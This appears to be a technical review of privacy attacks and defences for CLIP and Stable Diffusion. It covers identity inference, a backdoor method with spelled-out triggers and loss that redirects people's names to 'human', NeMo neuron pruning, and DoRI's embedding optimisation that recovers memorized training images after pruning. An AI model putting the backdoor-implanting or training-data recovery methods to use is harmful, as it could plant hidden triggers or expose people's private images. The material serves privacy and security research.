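Another objection is weaker against the identity test than against ordinary membership inference. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who presents a membership inference attack to a judge as evidence. The accused company can discredit it by showing that it also flags close neighbours of the training examples, such as similar pictures that the company never used. In an identity test, flagging another picture of the same person is not a mistake, because the claim concerns the person rather than a particular file. The neighbours that could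 discredit an identity test are other people, especially relatives who look alike and share a surname.

Webster and Furon take a middle position. They know Zhang and colleagues' argument, but think that because a face gives little clue to a person's name, an attacker can have some confidence in a positive result even without knowing who was in the training data. That seems right, and it makes a positive result a good reason to demand an answer from a company. But it does not prove unauthorised use, as Hintersdorf's team had hoped such a test could. Even a perfect test would show only that pictures of the person were in the data, and the company might have licensed them from a photographer or a news agency.

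Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger evidence, including hidden random markers, watermarks, and long or detailed pieces of the training data recovered from the model. Recovered pieces are persuasive because a model is very unlikely to produce them by accident.

### Removing names and faces

If a person turns out to be in the training data, retraining CLIP without them is expensive. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues proposed a fix that uses backdoors, takes a few minutes and does not require the original training data. Struppek and colleagues had already suggested that backdoors could remove people's names. The 2023 paper developed the idea for CLIP and extended it to faces.

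The researchers make training examples by replacing a random word in ordinary captions with the name, which serves as the trigger. "A boat on a lake" might become "A boat Joe Biden a lake". The encoder should give this caption the embedding that the original encoder gives to "A boat human a lake".

Let M be the original encoder, M′ the copy under training, and θ and θ′ their weights. G is a set of ordinary captions, R a set of captions containing names to remove, and d the cosine similarity. Training minimises

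L = −(1/|G|) Σ_{x∈G} d(M(x), M′(x)) − α (1/|R|) Σ_{x∈R} d(Δ(x), M′(x)) + β‖θ′ − θ‖

where Δ(x) is the target embedding, with the neutral word in place of the name. The first term keeps ordinary captions where they were, and the second moves the names to their new meaning. The last term discourages large changes to the weights. The constants α and β set the balance, and for the smaller text encoder the researchers used 0.6 and 0.01.

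They tested the method only on people whom the identity inference attack had correctly identified, so the attack's success rate started at 100%. It fell to 0% after they removed up to 64 names at once. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, fell by only 0.05 percentage points, or 0.68 points without the term that limits weight changes. The removal also affected Stable Diffusion, where prompts with Adam Sandler's name no longer produced a recognisable Sandler, though the pose and background often stayed much the same.

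Faces were much harder to remove. To remove a person, the researchers trained the image encoder on around 30 photographs of them, so that it would give every picture of that person the average embedding of many celebrities' faces. This worked for one or two people. When they tried to remove 64, the attack still succeeded on 11.6% of them in one model and on about half in another. The researchers suggest this is because a name is always spelled the same way while a face changes with angle, light and age, and because CLIP places faces close together, which makes it difficult to move one without disturbing the rest.

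Removing 64 faces from CLIP cut its accuracy at naming celebrities in general from 53.98% to 0.24%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 68.73% to 43.99%. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the loss of performance as slight, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the encoder had largely lost the ability to tell people apart. Removing 64 names instead left accuracy on the celebrity test at 52.71%.

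Changing both encoders brought the attack's success to 0% for every number of people tested, but did the same damage to the image encoder. Only the text version is practical for most purposes. It responds to one particular name, so the authors expect that "Terminator" might still lead to Arnold Schwarzenegger. They reject a simpler filter that blocks certain names, because the developer would have to distribute a list of the people who wanted privacy. The modified encoder partly reveals the same list, since anyone can try a name and see whether it gives almost the same embedding as "human".

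It is also doubtful that the method removes the information. Hintersdorf and his colleagues measured success with the identity inference attack, which looks people up by the same names that the training had redirected, so a success rate of 0% shows only that the redirection works. When only the text encoder changes, anyone who pairs the unchanged image encoder with a public copy of the original text encoder can recover the old matches. Changing the image encoder as well largely prevents this, but the researchers did not test whether further training could bring the identities back, and they offer no formal guarantee. They write that the GDPR entitles someone who withdraws consent to have their data deleted from the trained model as well as the dataset. Giving a person's name a new meaning makes them harder to find but does not delete their data from the model.

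## Where diffusion models store copied training images, 2024 to 2026

Hintersdorf and Struppek also had trouble deleting information from image generators. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and four colleagues described a seemingly permanent way to stop a diffusion model from copying particular training images. A year later, the same five authors and Antoni Kowalczuk showed in *Finding DoRI* that the images were still in the model.

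### NeMo: a few neurons for each image

Most earlier defences changed the prompt, its text embedding or the model's attention to it during generation. That can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the defence out. Retraining without the copied images is slow and expensive. Hintersdorf and Struppek, who share first authorship, wanted a change to the model itself that required little computation.

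They looked in the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network that predicts the noise. If z is the network's current representation of the picture and y the text embedding, each layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V, with Q = zW_Q, K = yW_K and V = yW_V

The W matrices are learned weights and d is a scaling constant. The softmax sets how much each area of the picture draws on each position in the prompt, and the value layer V supplies the content. The researchers searched only the seven value layers in the first half of the network. Blocking the key layers (K) also reduced copying, but the pictures often stopped matching the prompt. Switching off neurons in the convolutional layers, which process the picture itself, did not help.

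NeMo needs a quick way to tell whether a prompt still triggers a copy. For a memorized prompt, even the first denoising step looks much the same whatever the random starting noise x_T. The researchers therefore compute

δ = ε_θ(x_T, T, y) − x_T

for ten samples of starting noise (T is the highest noise level) and compare the results in pairs with a standard measure of structural similarity. If the highest score is above 0.428, the prompt counts as memorized. That threshold is one standard deviation above the average for ordinary LAION captions.

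Next, NeMo looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorized prompt. For neuron i in layer l, it computes

z_i^l(y) = (a_i^l(y) − μ_i^l) / σ_i^l

where a is the neuron's average absolute activation for the prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over ordinary prompts. NeMo first switches off every neuron with a z-score beyond 5 in either direction. If the pictures are still too similar, it lowers the cutoff by 0.25 and tries again. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer, because some fluctuate so much on ordinary prompts that the z-score misses them.

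This produces too many candidate neurons, so NeMo switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. It removes from the list any neuron that can be switched back on without raising the similarity above the threshold. This step cut the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim memorization and from 674.5 to 21 for template memorization.

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 500 LAION prompts that earlier researchers had identified as memorized. For the verbatim prompts, switching off the chosen neurons reduced similarity to the training image, measured by SSCD score, from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough. Two neurons in the first layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of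 the verbatim prompts.

Template memorization was harder to trace to a few neurons. About a third of these prompts involved 50 neurons or more, and in a few cases switching off over 100 did not stop the copying. The SSCD score against the original could not show whether switching off neurons reduced the copying, because it compares whole images and was already near zero beforehand. The researchers instead measured how much the generated images changed when they switched the neurons off.

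Image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons turned off. But existing defences that adjust the prompt's embedding suppressed copying about as well, so NeMo's main advantage was that its effect would be permanent. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that a developer could prune the neurons to stop the copying permanently, then release the model without further safeguards. This claim fits badly with a caveat in the same paper, that the neurons they found trigger the copying and other parts of the network then carry it out. If so, the weights that produce the copied image remain after pruning.

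### DoRI: recovering the images

NeMo had tested each image with only one prompt. *Finding DoRI*, on which Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and Struppek are equal first authors, examined whether some other input would make the model produce the image again. DoRI directly adjusts the 59,136 numbers in a Stable Diffusion v1.4 text embedding, so its inputs are not limited to text that a person could type.

The search starts from the embedding of the original caption and repeats the update

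y ← y − η ∇_y ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

Here x_t is the memorized image with noise ε mixed in, θ is the weights of the pruned model, and η is the step size. The error is the same one that training reduces, but the weights stay fixed and the embedding changes. Each step uses fresh noise and a new noise level, so the final embedding has to work from any starting noise.

The researchers also tested Wanda, another pruning method, which removes 1% of the weights in a different set of layers. The table gives the memorization rate for verbatim cases, which was 0.98 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 1.00 in v2.0 before any treatment.

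| Model and treatment | Original prompts | Optimized embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4, NeMo pruning | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| v1.4, Wanda pruning | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| v1.4, fine-tuning the whole model | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| v2.0, NeMo pruning | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| v2.0, Wanda pruning | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| v2.0, fine-tuning the whole model | not given | 0.06 |

After NeMo pruning, a single update raised the rate in v1.4 to 0.73. Pruning had also been less effective than it appeared in the first paper. With the original captions, one image in five still appeared at least once in ten attempts.

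The researchers found that a search over 59,136 numbers can make the model reproduce images it had not memorized. After 1,000 steps, they could reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, so recovering an image does not by itself show that the model memorized it. But memorized images came back within about ten steps, while ordinary photographs took about 500, and even pictures the model had generated from other prompts took about 200.

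They therefore stopped every search at 50 steps. At that point the rate for non-memorized images was 0.00 in the main results and 0.02 elsewhere in the paper. Limiting the embedding's overall size widened the gap between memorized and non-memorized images. Ordinary photographs took 2,000 steps when the limit was the largest size the researchers could get from real text, and 10,000 when it was the smallest. Even with the smallest limit, the pruned models reproduced memorized images within 50 steps. This is good evidence that the pruned models retain something specific to those images.

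Despite these numbers, DoRI is of limited use to an attacker, because the search requires both the model's weights and a copy of the image being recovered. Kowalczuk and colleagues present it as a diagnostic test, which is most useful when someone has asked a developer to delete their picture from a public model. They also suggest that if an image is easy to recover, this could be evidence that it was in the training data, which would make DoRI a kind of membership inference.

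Pruning may still protect a model whose users can only type prompts. The researchers used an existing method to search for text prompts that would bring the images back after pruning, and it found none.

### The case against local storage

Memorization would be local if a small, fixed set of weights stored each image, so that removing those weights removed the image. Besides the failure of pruning, the paper gives three pieces of evidence against memorization being local.

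In one test of the inputs, the researchers started from 100 random embeddings and searched from each for an embedding that would make the model reproduce the same memorized image. All 100 searches succeeded. The resulting embeddings stayed close to their starting points and were slightly more spread out than the originals. Starting from the captions of 100 unrelated images gave similar results.

The researchers then compared the network's activations for these 100 embeddings, using the same starting noise each time. They expected the activations to be much more consistent, since the embeddings all produced the same image, but the activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorized images.

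Finally, they ran NeMo and Wanda on the different embeddings and measured how much the selected weights overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the higher figures are misleading because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which the researchers counted as perfect agreement. Repeating NeMo with each newly found embedding did not make the model resistant. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the images but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

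These results make it very doubtful that anyone can find all the weights behind an image by watching how the network responds to one prompt. They are weaker evidence that the image isn't stored in any compact location. In the value layers that NeMo examines, the activations are the text embedding multiplied by fixed weights, so widely scattered embeddings will give different activations there regardless of what the model has stored. The similar variation that the researchers found throughout the network is more informative, though they accept that other components, such as the self-attention layers, might show some locality.

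*Beyond Memorization* (2025), a paper on training image generators without copying protected work, cites the DoRI preprint under a title that describes memorization as "less local than assumed". This milder wording fits the evidence better than the later "not local".

DoRI clearly refutes the claim that pruning the neurons NeMo identifies removes the image, but not NeMo's experimental finding that, for many captions, a handful of neurons connects the caption to its image. Switching off those neurons usually breaks the connection, while switching off random ones does not. NeMo's caveat about the rest of the network was right, but NeMo was wrong to promise permanent protection despite it.

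### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues replaced pruning with a method that adjusts all the weights of the noise-predicting network. For each memorized image, they first make a set of substitutes that show similar content but differ in detail. NeMo is still useful here, because a pruned model given the original caption produces suitable pictures. They then use DoRI to find embeddings that trigger the copy, and train the model to produce the substitutes from them:

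L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x̃_t, t, y_adv)‖² + L_DM

where x̃_t is a substitute with noise added, y_adv is an embedding found by DoRI, and L_DM is the usual training error on other LAION pictures, which keeps the model's general ability intact. The search continues during training, so the model meets new triggers as it changes.

After five passes through the data, DoRI could recover only 2% of the verbatim images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Image quality did not suffer. The standard distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, fell from 14.44 to 13.61. Under attack, the removed images had an average SSCD similarity score of 0.36, compared with 0.48 for images the model had never memorized, so by this measure they were no easier to recover. Further training on unrelated images raised the memorization rate only to 3%.

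The method also worked on template memorization. On a measure that scores the foreground separately, optimized embeddings raised the memorization rate after NeMo pruning from 0.00 back up to 0.35. After fine-tuning, the rate with optimized embeddings reached only 0.07, the same as for non-memorized images.

Other methods did worse. SISS, which fine-tunes a model to forget a chosen image, left 39% of the images recoverable. Two methods designed to remove whole concepts, such as an artistic style, left nearly all of them recoverable. The new method takes much more computing time than pruning, and the developer must already know which images the model has memorized. The researchers also tried training only small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, but this failed. They take this as further evidence that memorization is spread through the model, though the add-ons could also have been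 too limited for the task.

### Other accounts from 2026

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, revived the idea of a compact location. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer. They scored each head by

S = 1 − cos(A_c, A_u)

where A_c is the head's pattern of attention with the prompt and A_u its pattern with an empty prompt. For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers had unusually high scores. Suppressing the prompt-specific part of the top three heads in each of those four layers cut the average SSCD score in Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing the same in the next four layers cut it only to 0.43.

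The result agrees with NeMo. Within the first four layers, the selected heads contain 77% of the neurons that NeMo identifies. Each of these layers has eight heads, so three chosen at random would contain about 37.5%. This is more overlap than chance would produce, although three heads out of eight is a large share to call "a few".

Lian and colleagues do not cite DoRI or report a test against its embeddings. They show that suppressing certain heads stops the original caption from producing its image, which is the same kind of evidence that NeMo offered. This evidence identifies where the prompt affects generation, but it does not show that the image is stored there, since DoRI recovered images after NeMo had blocked a similar link between prompt and image.

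Two other papers locate the trigger in the prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads short prompts to 77 positions by repeating the end-of-text marker. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that this padding matters more than the words' own embeddings. The pictures still resembled the original copies when they blanked out the words' embeddings, with an SSCD score of 0.42, but the score fell to 0.07 when they blanked out the padding instead. They think this is because CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole caption in the end marker, which the padding then repeats dozens of times. Padding with exclamation marks instead and blanking out the one remaining end marker nearly eliminated the copying.

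Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found a less regular pattern. In verbatim cases, the model attends unusually strongly to the end marker and to other positions that vary from prompt to prompt. In template cases, it attends to the end marker no more than usual, so a defence that targets the marker can fail. Their defence finds the unusual positions for each prompt and steers generation away from the copy.

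Kim and No cite DoRI but do not test its embeddings in their main experiments. Changing the padding would not stop DoRI, which skips the tokenizer and supplies the finished embedding. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with earlier defences across two models and both types of memorization, but they list no attack with optimized embeddings. Their approach is consistent with DoRI's result, though, because they accept that the image may remain in the weights and try only to keep it out of the output.

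In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that memorized prompts cause abnormally large changes to the picture from one denoising step to the next. They make no claim about where in the network the images are stored. Their program learns the normal range of these changes from 50 ordinary generations and corrects the process when it goes too far outside that range. In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, no memorized images remained. Their main experiments do not include DoRI's embeddings either. Testing them would be interesting because the program monitors the generation process and does not depend on recognising the prompt.

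"Local" can also describe a region of the image. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) identifies which parts of a generated image the model has copied. A copied background can be local in this sense even if the weights that produce it are spread throughout the network. The paper therefore does not conflict with DoRI, and DoRI's embeddings would not test the paper's main claim.

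### Old models and a short list of prompts

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose it because it is the only model with a large public list of memorized prompts. Only 112 of the 500 prompts on that list produce verbatim copies. Kim and No found that some of the prompts produce a copy only with certain starting noise, while others seem to be matched to the wrong training image. They built a stricter set of 458 prompts, mostly from another collection.

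Developers of later models removed more duplicates from their training data, which seems to have reduced copying. When Lian and colleagues ran the 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, only 32 gave an SSCD score above 0.30, which is well below the usual threshold for a copy. But the prompts came from searches of older models, so they could easily miss images that only a newer model has memorized. Researchers can't run DoRI's test properly on a newer model until they know which images it has memorized.
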